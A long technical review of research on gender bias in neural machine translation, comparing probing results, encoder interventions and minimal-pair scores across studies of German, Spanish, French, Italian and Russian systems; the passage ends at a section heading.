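The table below shows the translation results from the study's preprint and published paper. The figures without Russian are the same in both.

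| Target | System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Accuracy, Russian added | ΔG, Russian added | ΔS, Russian added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Bilingual | 64.10 | 5.70 | 8.30 | – | – | – |
| German | Shared | 53.86 | 23.59 | 8.33 | 51.65 | 28.48 | 6.82 |
| German | Language-specific | 56.28 | 17.45 | 7.83 | 65.48 | 8.62 | 8.09 |
| Spanish | Bilingual | 46.00 | 22.90 | 2.40 | – | – | – |
| Spanish | Shared | 51.67 | 24.77 | 5.49 | 44.78 | 43.35 | 6.82 |
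| Spanish | Language-specific | 54.19 | 20.73 | 7.64 | 57.90 | 14.60 | 21.47 |
| French | Bilingual | 42.18 | 21.59 | 14.16 | – | – | – |
| French | Shared | 45.55 | 24.99 | 0.06 | 43.67 | 36.86 | 2.34 |
| French | Language-specific | 45.81 | 28.45 | 5.64 | 49.10 | 21.51 | 11.43 |
| Russian | Bilingual | 35.50 | 36.70 | 4.10 | – | – | – |
| Russian | Shared | – | – | – | 35.44 | 33.00 | 6.32 |
| Russian | Language-specific | – | – | – | 32.07 | 36.01 | 11.62 |

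Without Russian, the language-specific system is more accurate than the shared one by 2.4 points for German, 2.5 for Spanish and 0.3 for French. The French difference is about ten of the 3,888 sentences, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs. In French, the language-specific system also has a larger ΔG and a larger ΔS, and it produced 4.63 masculine forms for each feminine one, compared with 3.88 for the shared system. For French, then, only the 0.3-point gain in accuracy supports the paper's conclusion that the language-specific design is less biased.

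The two systems differ more in the results with Russian. In Spanish, the language-specific system has an accuracy of 57.90 percent, compared with 44.78 percent for the shared system, but its ΔS is also much larger, at 21.47 compared with 6.82. The language-specific system, which encodes more gender information, is right more often, but its performance depends more on whether people hold jobs typical of their gender.

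Costa-jussà and colleagues explain the shared system's smaller ΔS by its low accuracy. If a system does badly on both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, there is less room for a difference between them. They don't report accuracy separately for the two groups, so their results don't test this directly. Several comparisons count against it as a general rule:

- The French bilingual system has the lowest accuracy of the nine systems trained without Russian, and the highest ΔS.
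- The shared and language-specific French systems have almost equal accuracy without Russian, but their ΔS differs by more than five points.
- In Russian, the language-specific system is less accurate than the shared one and has the larger ΔS.

Across the nine systems trained without Russian, the correlation between accuracy and ΔS is only 0.14, but excluding the French bilingual system raises it to 0.78. With so few systems, neither figure is reliable.

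A strong masculine default may explain the Spanish result better than low accuracy does, because stereotypes can have little effect on the output of a system that translates nearly everyone as a man. The log-odds model from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose that "mechanic" has a prior of −2.2 and "receptionist" a prior of +1, and that "she" adds 1.5 to the score and "he" subtracts 1.5 from it. Two systems both choose the feminine form when the score is above zero, but one has a masculine default that lowers every score by 3.

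| Sentence | Type | Score with extra default | Correct? | Score without it | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic, "he" | Pro-stereotypical | −6.7 | Yes | −3.7 | Yes |
| Mechanic, "she" | Anti-stereotypical | −3.7 | No | −0.7 | No |
| Receptionist, "he" | Anti-stereotypical | −3.5 | Yes | −0.5 | Yes |
| Receptionist, "she" | Pro-stereotypical | −0.5 | No | 2.5 | Yes |

Removing the extra default raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. It also creates a stereotype gap, because the second system gets both pro-stereotypical sentences right but only one of the anti-stereotypical ones. The stereotype is equally strong in both systems, but it doesn't show in the first system's results because that system uses masculine forms for everyone. The pronoun's contribution is also the same in both, so accuracy and ΔS can both rise without any change in how well the system encodes or uses the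 cue.

The Spanish results with Russian added to the training data fit this account, since ΔG falls from 43.35 in the shared system to 14.60 in the language-specific one. With Russian included, German and French also show a smaller ΔG and a larger ΔS in the language-specific system. But a weaker masculine default can't be the whole explanation, because only Spanish shows this pattern without Russian in the training data, and the Russian translations don't show it.

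### Does encoded gender explain accuracy?

Costa-jussà and colleagues report that systems with more encoded gender translate gender more accurately. The bilingual German system supports this, with the most gender information and an accuracy of 64.10 percent. The language-specific system also has more gender information and higher accuracy than the shared one in German, Spanish and French. But the published paper compares only five encoders: three bilingual ones, the shared one and the English encoder of the language-specific system. A correlation across so few cases can easily come from another difference between them, such as size or overall translation quality. For example, the language-specific system also scored between 0.6 and 1.5 BLEU points higher than the shared one.

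The language-specific system provides a more direct test because its English encoder produces the same vectors for a sentence whatever the target language is. With Russian added, the system's translation accuracy was 65.48 percent for German, 57.90 for Spanish, 49.10 for French and 32.07 for Russian. The amount of gender information in the source representation can't explain any of these differences, so they must come from the decoders, the target languages or the scoring.

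Adding Russian to the training data leads to a similar conclusion. The classifier's accuracy changed little, ranging from a gain of 1 percent to a loss of 3 percent. Translation accuracy changed much more, rising 9.2 points in German for the language-specific system and falling 6.9 points in Spanish for the shared system.

Russian is also the only language where the shared system did better than the language-specific one, at 35.44 percent against 32.07, even though the language-specific encoder contained more gender information. The researchers describe all the systems' performance in Russian as close to random. They note that Russian has no feminine form for "CEO", "physician", "lawyer" or "sheriff", and that speakers rarely use the feminine form of "driver". When a language has no commonly used feminine word, encoding more gender information won't help the decoder choose one. So the Russian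 results don't count against the argument that encoded gender is necessary.

Some other errors have more to do with vocabulary than with the encoder. The systems translated "guard" as feminine in Spanish probably because "la guardia", which usually refers to the police, is grammatically feminine. They sometimes translated "mechanic" into Russian as the feminine word for mechanics, the branch of physics. French "l'analyste" and Italian "l'analista" can each be either gender.

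The preprint also compares translation errors with classifier errors. Every occupation that all the systems often translated with the wrong gender was also among the 20 words that at least one classifier misclassified most often. The researchers concluded that the gender in the source representation affects the final errors. The overlap is weak evidence because there were 16 lists of classifier errors, one for each combination of eight encoders and two types of word. Together the lists contain about 40 different words, including most of the occupations that are common in the test, so many of the matches were probably due to chance.

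The researchers split the WinoMT sentences at random, which also limits what the classifier's accuracy can show. Sentences built from the same templates and occupations could be in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have learned only how a pronoun affects the vectors in those templates. The researchers could have tested whether it works on other text by keeping some templates and occupations out of the training set. The 2022 paper acknowledges that WinoMT contains unnatural sentences and logical failures, and that these could slightly affect its conclusions.

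### Where the decoder gets the gender from

A difference in how the decoders use the vectors could explain why similar encoders led to different accuracy. Costa-jussà and colleagues therefore measured how much each source word contributes when the decoder produces a gendered article, such as "la" in "la jefa" ("the chief", when she is a woman). An attention weight alone can mislead, because a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. They multiplied the two, using the length of

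α × f(h)

where α is the attention weight, h is the encoder's vector for the source word, and f is the transformation that the decoder applies to that vector before adding it to the mixture.

In 100 sentences, the shared system relied more on "The" and the occupation word, while the language-specific system relied more on the rest of the sentence. The paper concludes that this wider attention helps the language-specific system find gender cues. This is plausible because the rest of the sentence includes the pronoun. But it also includes the verb and the other person, and the researchers didn't measure the pronoun's share separately, so the result doesn't show that the decoder used "she".

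Costa-jussà and colleagues also explain the Spanish bilingual system's low accuracy in opposite ways in the two versions of the study. In the preprint, they examine the first two decoder layers and attribute the low accuracy to the second layer spreading its attention widely. In the published paper, they show layer 5, where the same system depends heavily on "The", and they attribute the low accuracy to this concentration because the vector for "The" contains little gender information. Both observations may be correct for their layers. But if either wide or narrow attention can explain the same failure, the attention pattern is not strong evidence for what caused it.

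Researchers could learn more than either pattern shows by replacing the vector for "she" with the vector for "he", leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the article changes from "la" to "el".

### Does sharing discard gender?

Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the shared encoder contains less gender information because it has to use the same parameters for every language. This pushes it towards features that the languages have in common, and it discards features specific to one language, such as gender.

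If sharing were the main cause, the bilingual systems should do best, because they share nothing with other language pairs. They do best in German, but in Spanish and French they are less accurate than the shared system, by 5.7 and 3.4 points respectively. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the bilingual systems also had less training data, which could hide a benefit from not sharing.

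Lena Cabrera and Jan Niehues came closer to testing it in *Gender Lost In Translation*. They deliberately pushed multilingual models towards language-independent representations and measured whether gender survived. If such representations lose gender, the translations should have become worse at preserving it. They tried three methods, alone and in some combinations:

- They removed a connection in the middle of the encoder that adds a layer's input to its output. The connection ties each vector closely to the word in its position, and so to the word order of the source language.
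- They added a penalty during training for differences between the representations of a sentence and of its translation.
- They trained a classifier to identify the source language from the encoder's vectors, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail.

The test used 278 sentences from TED talks, translated in both directions between French and Italian. The training data had no direct translations between the two languages, only translations between each of them and a bridge language. The researchers counted how many gender-marked words matched the reference translation and how many matched a version of it with the opposite gender.

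When English was the bridge language, the unmodified model's direct translations were no closer to the correct reference than to the gender-swapped one, while those of all the modified models were closer to the correct one. In the model that combined the first and third methods, 43.0 percent of the gender-marked words were correct and 20.8 percent had the wrong gender. A strong masculine default remained. Of the words that should have been masculine, 53.4 percent were correct and 10.4 percent had the wrong gender, while for feminine words the two shares were almost equal.

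The improvement looks like evidence that language-independent representations preserve gender better. But the unmodified model could hardly translate directly between French and Italian at all. Cabrera Pérez (2023), in *It Wasn’t He*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives more detailed results for sentences in which speakers describe themselves, such as "I felt alienated". With English as the bridge, they imply the following shares for direct translation:

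| Gender-marked words | Correct gender | Wrong gender | Matched neither reference | Correct, as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, unmodified model | 4.0% | 7.8% | 88.2% | 34% |
| Feminine, modified model | 20.2% | 36.3% | 43.5% | 36% |
| Masculine, unmodified model | 8.2% | 2.3% | 89.5% | 78% |
| Masculine, modified model | 48.2% | 9.6% | 42.2% | 83% |

The modified model produced about five times as many correct feminine words and nearly five times as many wrong ones. Among the words that matched either reference, the share with the correct gender hardly changed. In these sentences, the modifications mainly helped the model produce the expected words. When the unmodified model translated the same sentences through English, 53.2 percent of its masculine words were correct, so its failure was specific to direct translation.

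The thesis also contains a probe that the published paper leaves out. Cabrera Pérez used it to test whether translations improved because the encoder preserved gender information better. She averaged the encoder's vectors over each French, Italian or Spanish source sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the sentence's gender-marked words were masculine or feminine. With English as the bridge language, the classifier's accuracy was 62.3 percent for the unmodified model and averaged 63.4 percent for the five modified ones. With Spanish as the bridge, it was 63.9 percent before modification and 62.4 percent after. When she classified individual tokens instead of sentences, the results varied widely and showed no consistent direction.

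Neither the translations nor the probe supports the claim that more language-independent representations lose gender. The probe isn't very sensitive, though. With two roughly balanced classes, chance accuracy is about 50 percent, and the probe did only a little better, even on sentences that state gender openly. Averaging the vectors could hide a cue that the decoder can still find in a single word. In one of the modified models, the probe recognised 83.9 percent of the masculine sentences but only 39.8 percent of the feminine ones, which suggests that it often predicted "masculine" regardless of the sentence.

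The two studies also differ in what their encoders had to preserve. All of Cabrera Pérez's models shared one encoder and one decoder, so none of them shows what separate encoders would have done. Her source languages have similar systems of grammatical gender, so a representation that suits all of them is unlikely to drop gender. The encoders in the Barcelona study had to take gender from an English pronoun and make it available for a noun that English does not mark for gender. Sharing an encoder could still weaken that step, but the only evidence is the difference between the shared and language-specific encoders, which also differ in how many parameters they have for English.

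## French and English: does the model use the gender it encodes?

A probe can find gender in a translation model's vectors even when the model gets the gender of its output wrong. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested translation from French into English in *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*. Their probe identified gender with about 90 percent accuracy, but the model produced the correct pronoun in only 52.4 percent of sentences. Two 2022 studies by the same four researchers help show where the pronoun's gender comes from.

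### One pronoun to choose

All the test sentences follow one pattern:

- French: [article] [occupation] a terminé son travail.
- English: The [occupation] has finished [his or her] work.

English "his" and "her" agree with the owner, while French "son" agrees with the thing owned. "Travail" (work) is masculine, so "son travail" can mean "his work" or "her work". The only gender cue is in the subject, and French can mark it in several ways:

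| Where French marks gender | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | le boulanger / la boulangère (the baker) | 1,788 |
| Article only | le cinéaste / la cinéaste (the film-maker) | 832 |
| Noun only | l'assistant / l'assistante (the assistant) | 502 |
| Nowhere | l'artiste (the artist) | 272 |

The 3,394 sentences divide equally between "his" and "her". Where French marks no gender, the same French sentence appears twice, once with each pronoun in the English reference. The English noun shows the person's gender, as "actress" does, in only about 5 percent of cases.

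The researchers used JoeyNMT, a toolkit designed for teaching, to train a Transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and about 76 million parameters on 4.8 million sentence pairs. The model produced the right pronoun in 78.5 percent of the masculine sentences and 26.3 percent of the feminine ones.

The model sometimes made errors other than choosing the wrong gender. When both "la" and the noun marked the subject as feminine, it wrote "her" in 33.3 percent of sentences, "his" in 18.5 percent, and in the rest either another word, such as "its", or no possessive at all. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* that some feminine occupation nouns also name machines. "Cafetière", for example, can mean a woman who runs a bar or a coffee maker. The masculine default was much clearer when only the noun marked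 the subject as feminine, as in "l'assistante". The model then wrote "her" in 7.2 percent of sentences and "his" in 59.4 percent.

The task is not especially hard, since eTranslation, the European Commission's system, chose the correct pronoun in 90.9 percent of the sentences. But when the French had no gender cue, it wrote "his" 94.1 percent of the time. Like the strong-cue model described earlier, it follows a cue reliably but defaults to the masculine without one.

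### Gender in every token

The researchers trained linear probes to predict the subject's gender from the vector of a single token. They used three quarters of the sentences for training and the rest for testing, and probed every French token after the occupation noun. In the decoder they probed the word "the", which is the same for men and women, and then all the English tokens together. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, report these accuracies, in percent:

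| Layer | a | terminé | son | travail | Full stop | End marker | English "the" | All English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 89.5 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
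| 6 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 84.7 |

The highest possible accuracy is about 96 percent, because some of the French sentences have no gender cue and a probe can only guess on those. The vector for "son" therefore contains most of the available gender information by the last encoder layer, although the word has the same form whether it means "his" or "her". The full stop's vector also indicates the baker's gender.

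Replacing the article with "chaque" ("each"), which has one form for both genders, lowered the probe's accuracy for "son" in the last layer to about 70 percent. Adding "français" or "française" ("French") to the subject raised it to 99.7 percent, so the encoder appears to combine information from every gendered word in the subject. Inserting "que cette femme critiquait" ("whom this woman criticised") after the subject lowered accuracy to 69.3 percent in the first layer but left it at 89.1 percent in the last. The deeper layers therefore keep the subject's gender available despite another gendered word nearby. However, the inserted words were the same for male and female subjects, so a probe trained on such sentences could have learned to discount them.

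### Replacing vectors inside the encoder

The subject's gender could reach the English pronoun by three routes:

- The decoder attends directly to the French subject.
- The decoder's vector for the English noun takes up the gender of the French subject and passes it on to the pronoun.
- The encoder adds the subject's gender to the vector for "son", and the decoder attends to that vector.

To test the route through "son", the researchers replaced its vector in the encoder's output and left all the other vectors unchanged. They took a feminine vector from "la pharmacienne a terminé son travail" (a female pharmacist) and a masculine one from "le facteur a terminé son travail" (a male postal worker). They also made a neutral vector by averaging "son" over the whole test set. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* gives the resulting pronouns:

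| Vector used for "son" | "her" | "his" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Feminine | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| Neutral | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Masculine | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |

The feminine vector raised the share of "her" by 3.9 points, almost entirely by replacing other wordings rather than "his". The masculine vector didn't reduce the share of "her". A probe can read gender from the vector for "son" with 90 percent accuracy, yet changing that vector hardly affects the pronoun.

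The French-language study uses a more sensitive measure. The researchers forced the decoder to begin with the correct English words, such as "The baker has finished", and recorded the probability of "his" as the next word. For each occupation u they calculated

r(u) = 1 − P("his" | feminine subject) / P("his" | masculine subject)

The value of r is 0 if the subject's gender has no effect and 1 if a feminine subject rules out "his". The average was 0.46, so changing the subject from masculine to feminine roughly halved the probability of "his". In most sentences, the English words up to that point were identical for both genders, so the difference had to come from the French source.

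Wisniewski and colleagues then made three separate changes to the encoder:

| Change | Mean r | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "son" with an unknown word before the first layer | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.56 → 0.34 |
| Average the masculine and feminine vectors of "son" after the last layer | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.558 → 0.559 |
| Average the masculine and feminine vectors of the occupation noun after the last layer | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.558 → 0.549 |

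The first row starts from a different mean because the researchers excluded seven extreme values. The large effect in that row shows that the French word "son" matters, but the second row indicates that the gender encoded in the word's vector doesn't. "Son" may prompt the decoder to produce a possessive and take the owner's gender from other tokens. Alternatively, an unknown word in the middle of the sentence may disturb the vectors around it.

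The second and third changes had almost no effect, but the decoder may still use gender from the source, because each change removed it from only one word and the probes had found it in every token. With the occupation noun neutralised, the decoder could still get the subject's gender from "la", "a" or "terminé". None of these experiments removed gender from all the source vectors at once.

The researchers think correlations between English words explain most of the imbalance between "his" and "her". They say this needs further testing, and their other 2022 paper provides a test.

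### What the decoder would write without the source

For this comparison, the researchers trained a language model on the English half of the translation data. It has the same dimensions as the decoder but predicts the next word from the preceding English words alone. Both models received the beginning of the English sentence, and the translation model also received the French. The table shows the average probabilities that Wisniewski and colleagues report for each pronoun, and ratios calculated from those probabilities.

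| French subject | Language model: "his" | Language model: "her" | Ratio | Translation model: "his" | Translation model: "her" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| le boulanger (article and noun masculine) | 15.8% | 2.2% | 7.2 | 58.9% | 3.7% | 15.9 |
| la boulangère (article and noun feminine) | 15.8% | 2.2% | 7.2 | 27.8% | 21.6% | 1.3 |
| la cinéaste (only article feminine) | 9.8% | 2.2% | 4.5 | 21.3% | 24.8% | 0.9 |
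| l'artiste (no gender marked) | 10.9% | 1.6% | 6.8 | 48.5% | 7.4% | 6.6 |

The last row supports the researchers' interpretation. When the French has no gender cue, "his" is 6.6 times as likely as "her" in the translation model and 6.8 times as likely in the language model. The French source makes a possessive much more likely but barely changes the ratio between the two pronouns. The masculine default therefore seems to come from English word statistics, and a decoder could learn it even if the source representation contained no gender information.

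The second row shows that the model also uses the source's gender. A feminine subject cuts the ratio from 7.2 to 1.3, a large drop but not quite enough to make "her" the more likely word. In log-odds, the starting point is about −2.0 and the feminine subject adds about 1.7. These values are close to those of the invented weak-cue model, which had a prior of −2.2 and a cue that added 1.5. The comparison is approximate because the table gives averages over many occupations and the language model is a separate network, not the decoder.

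The cue also contributes less when the noun is rare. The model splits rare words into pieces. For feminine nouns common enough to stay whole, "her" was more likely than "his" (31.5 percent against 23.2 percent). For those split into three pieces, "his" was more likely (29.5 percent against 18.5 percent).

Training helps explain why the cue is too weak. A model learns from its errors, and it can often predict "his" correctly from the English words alone, so these sentences do little to strengthen the link between the French subject and the English pronoun. The researchers measured how much the test sentences would change the model if it trained on them. In the encoder, the changes from masculine sentences were only 65 to 77 percent as large as those from feminine ones.

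They then retrained the model with an extra penalty for confusing "his" or "her" with each other or with "its". Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for subjects with a feminine article and hardly changed for those with a masculine one. This pattern fits the explanation, but the model still failed on almost two thirds of the sentences with "la".

### Why a probe cannot show use

A probe's success may reflect what the probe itself has memorised, or information that has no effect on the model's output.

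The control for memorisation described earlier comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In a control task, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and the random labels with 71.2 percent. A more flexible probe reached 97.3 percent on parts of speech but 92.8 percent on the random labels, so its success is weaker evidence of what the vectors encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of these tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in a control task.

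The Paris team also tested its probes on random labels, and they scored between 45 and 51 percent. But the team assigned these labels to sentences rather than to words, so the training sentences could not help a probe predict the labels of new ones, and any probe would have scored about 50 percent. The gender probes' success on sentences outside their training set is better evidence against memorisation.

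A model can also encode a property that is not useful for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense with 82.8 percent accuracy in one of these models, compared with 82.9 percent in a matching model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent but was again nearly the same for both kinds of training data. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter inserted at random. The gender encoded in the French full stop could be a similar by-product.

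To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and observe the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's word predictions:

1. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it relied on from the vectors.
2. They repeated this until a new linear probe did no better than always choosing the commonest label.
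3. They measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.
4. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.
5. As a second control, they supplied the correct labels again and retrained the final step, to see whether accuracy recovered.

Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. The model therefore seemed to use parts of speech. A probe could also easily identify the start of a phrase, with 85.1 percent accuracy, but removing that information changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered word prediction accuracy, though six is too few for a firm estimate.

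Belinkov concludes from this literature that probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, while interventions may reveal what the model uses. The same review describes an experiment in which using a probe to alter a language model's vectors improved the model's subject-verb agreement, so probes do sometimes find information that a model uses.

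### Work since 2025

The method used to remove information affects the result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, removing grammatical roles such as subject and object lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 8.7 percent. But removing an equal number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7 percent, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The original method removed hundreds of directions, while an alternative called mean projection removes one per category, calculated from the average vectors. Mean projection lowered accuracy to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for random directions. BERT therefore does use grammatical roles, but much less than the original results indicated.

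Removing too little gender information can also mislead. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images, and finds a female signal in the middle layers even when the answer is "male". Removing a single gender direction from one layer reduced "female" answers for nurses to 30 percent. The paper attributes the remaining "female" answers to gender information in other directions, tokens and layers. The French experiments that changed one word at a time have the same limitation.

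Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that a language model simulating survey respondents did not necessarily use the demographic information it represented well. At some locations inside the model, the distances between demographic groups resembled the differences between those groups' real answers. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. The clearest causal effect was for a combination of attributes that the model represented relatively poorly.

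Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied speech translation in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros to isolate what the decoder had learned about the target language. The decoder alone was strongly biased toward masculine forms, as the English language model had been, but the complete system could use the audio to override this default.

### What each reading would have to show

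If the full stop's vector encodes gender but the decoder never uses that information, it can't affect the translation. It could do harm only if someone used the vectors for another purpose. To show that encoded gender harms translation, researchers would have to change it and see the output change in a stereotyped way, like the earlier switch from "assistente" to "segretaria".

The French results suggest that erasing gender from the encoder would not remove the masculine default and would probably cause more errors about women. If a model without this information treated "la boulangère" like "l'artiste", "his" would go from 1.3 times as likely as "her" to nearly seven times as likely.

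Showing that the model does use the gender it encodes also takes more than a successful probe or the Barcelona study's correlation between encoded gender and accuracy, because the decoder may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers would have to remove that information from every source token and check that the model then translates gender-marked sentences like unmarked ones. Removing the same number of random directions should have little effect on accuracy, and restoring the gender information should bring accuracy back. Substituting the opposite gender throughout the source representation should change "her" to "his" and "his" to "her".

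A system as accurate as eTranslation would suit this experiment better than the JoeyNMT model, which gets only 26.3 percent of feminine sentences right. Removing gender information could lower that figure by at most 26.3 points, even if every correct "her" depended on it.

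## Minimal pairs: does the model follow the pronoun or the stereotype?

Swapping "she" for "he" in the source sentence and checking whether the translation changes takes less work than replacing vectors inside a model. The two sentences form a minimal pair because they differ only in the gender cue. The swap shows whether the pronoun decides the output, but not where the model stores gender.

### How to score a pair

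In 2025 Manna and colleagues turned this check into a score called minimal pair accuracy. They matched each of the 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT with its anti-stereotypical counterpart and translated both into Italian. A pair counts as correct only if the occupation word has the right gender in both translations.

Take "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". If a system always uses one of the two Italian words for "librarian", there are four possible results:

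| Output for "she" | Output for "he" | Sentences correct | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| la bibliotecaria | il bibliotecario | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| la bibliotecaria | la bibliotecaria | 1 of 2 | No |
| il bibliotecario | il bibliotecario | 1 of 2 | No |
| il bibliotecario | la bibliotecaria | 0 of 2 | No |

All three systems in the 2025 study translated both versions of this sentence correctly. None ever wrote "la meccanica" for a mechanic referred to as "she", so they failed every pair about a mechanic.

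A system that ignores the pronoun falls in one of the two middle rows. Ordinary accuracy can make such a system look even better on everyday text. If 90 percent of the people in a text have jobs typical of their gender, a system that always follows the stereotype scores 90 percent but would still fail every pair.

On balanced pairs, sentence accuracy limits how much pair accuracy can differ from it. If a system translates a share *a* of the sentences correctly, its pair accuracy is at most *a* and at least 2*a* − 1, or zero if that is negative. With 95 percent of sentences correct, at least 90 percent of pairs are correct. Pair accuracy is therefore most informative for systems that get about half of the sentences right, and most of the systems tested so far are near that level.

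### Results from English into Italian

The 2025 study tested three encoder–decoder models. OPUS-MT translates only from English into Italian, while NLLB-200 and mBART are multilingual. In March 2026 Manna and colleagues applied the same test to the language model Llama 2 and to TowerBase and TowerInstruct, the two models built on it and trained for translation. The table shows ordinary accuracy on all of WinoMT and pair accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

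| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Both sentences right | Only one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | 78% | 16% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | 62% | 8% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | 54% | 8% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 79% | 8% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 77% | 11% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 52% | 11% |

OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase get exactly one sentence right in more than three quarters of the pairs, as a system would if it gave the occupation the same gender whatever the pronoun. Choosing each gender at random would get both sentences right in 25 percent of pairs, about twice Llama 2's rate. Even mBART, the best of the six, gets only one sentence right in most pairs.

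Neither model size nor overall translation quality explains the ranking. The NLLB-200 version tested has 600 million parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 2's seven billion, but it gets more than twice as many pairs right. The further training that turned Llama 2 into TowerBase improved its overall translation quality but not its pair accuracy.

The scores are somewhat too low, because a pair also fails when the software can't detect a gender in a correct translation such as "l'analista". The software detected no gender in 9.4 percent of Llama 2's WinoMT translations. If all of these were correct, and each was the only failure in its pair, Llama 2's pair accuracy would be about 32 percent. Even under this extreme assumption, most pairs would still fail.

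### Librarians are easier than mechanics

Manna and colleagues also split the correct pairs by the stereotype of the occupation. For OPUS-MT, 82 percent of them involved an occupation typical of women. Since each type of occupation makes up half of the pairs, these shares can be converted into a separate pair accuracy for each type:

| Model | Correct pairs that involve a female-typed occupation | Pair accuracy, female-typed occupations | Pair accuracy, male-typed occupations |
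|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| NLLB-200 | 69% | 42% | 19% |
| mBART | 62% | 48% | 29% |
| Llama 2 | 73% | 19% | 7% |
| TowerBase | 77% | 19% | 6% |
| TowerInstruct | 50% | 37% | 36% |

A masculine default combined with stereotypes would produce this difference. For "librarian", the stereotype favours the feminine form and the default favours the masculine, so they partly cancel out and the pronoun can decide the form. For "mechanic", both favour the masculine, and "she" has to outweigh both. The default is strong enough to affect female-typed occupations too. When a woman had one of these jobs, Llama 2 used the correct feminine form only 39.5 percent of the time, even though the pronoun and the stereotype both favoured it.

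OPUS-MT's results also show why a correct feminine form is weak evidence that a system used the pronoun. It gave the correct feminine form for 9.2 percent of the women in male-typed occupations, but got both sentences right in only about 2 percent of the pairs. In most cases where the feminine form was correct, it failed to produce a masculine form when the pronoun was "he". This would happen if it used a grammatically feminine word such as "la guardia" (guard) for both men and women.

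### Prior Bias

A wrong gender can result from a weak response to the pronoun, a strong default, or both. Manna and colleagues measure the default on its own by rewriting WinoMT sentences with "they". They call the resulting proportion of masculine and feminine forms Prior Bias. Neither gender is an error in these sentences, and how a system should translate them is a separate question.

| Model | Masculine forms with "they" | Feminine forms with "they" | Women translated correctly | Men translated correctly |
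|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 23.3% | 80.8% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 14.4% | 22.6% | 78.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 24.8% | 52.0% | 72.9% |

Comparing the second and third columns shows roughly how much difference "she" makes. It raises the share of feminine forms by only 8 or 9 points in Llama 2 and TowerBase, but by 27 points in TowerInstruct. The comparison slightly understates the effect, because translations with no detectable gender count as errors in the third column but are left out of the second.

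Manna and colleagues associate TowerInstruct's training on instructions with stronger use of the pronoun and a weaker masculine default. The results clearly show the weaker default but are less conclusive about stronger use of the pronoun, because pair accuracy can rise even if the pronoun's contribution stays the same. In the log-odds example, a system with the weak cue of ±1.5 fails the pair when the prior is −2.2 but passes it when the prior is −1.2.

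Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording the probability of the feminine form for "she", "he" and "they", not just the form the model produces. Wisniewski and colleagues took this approach when they measured how a French subject changed the probability of "his".

### Attention to the pronoun

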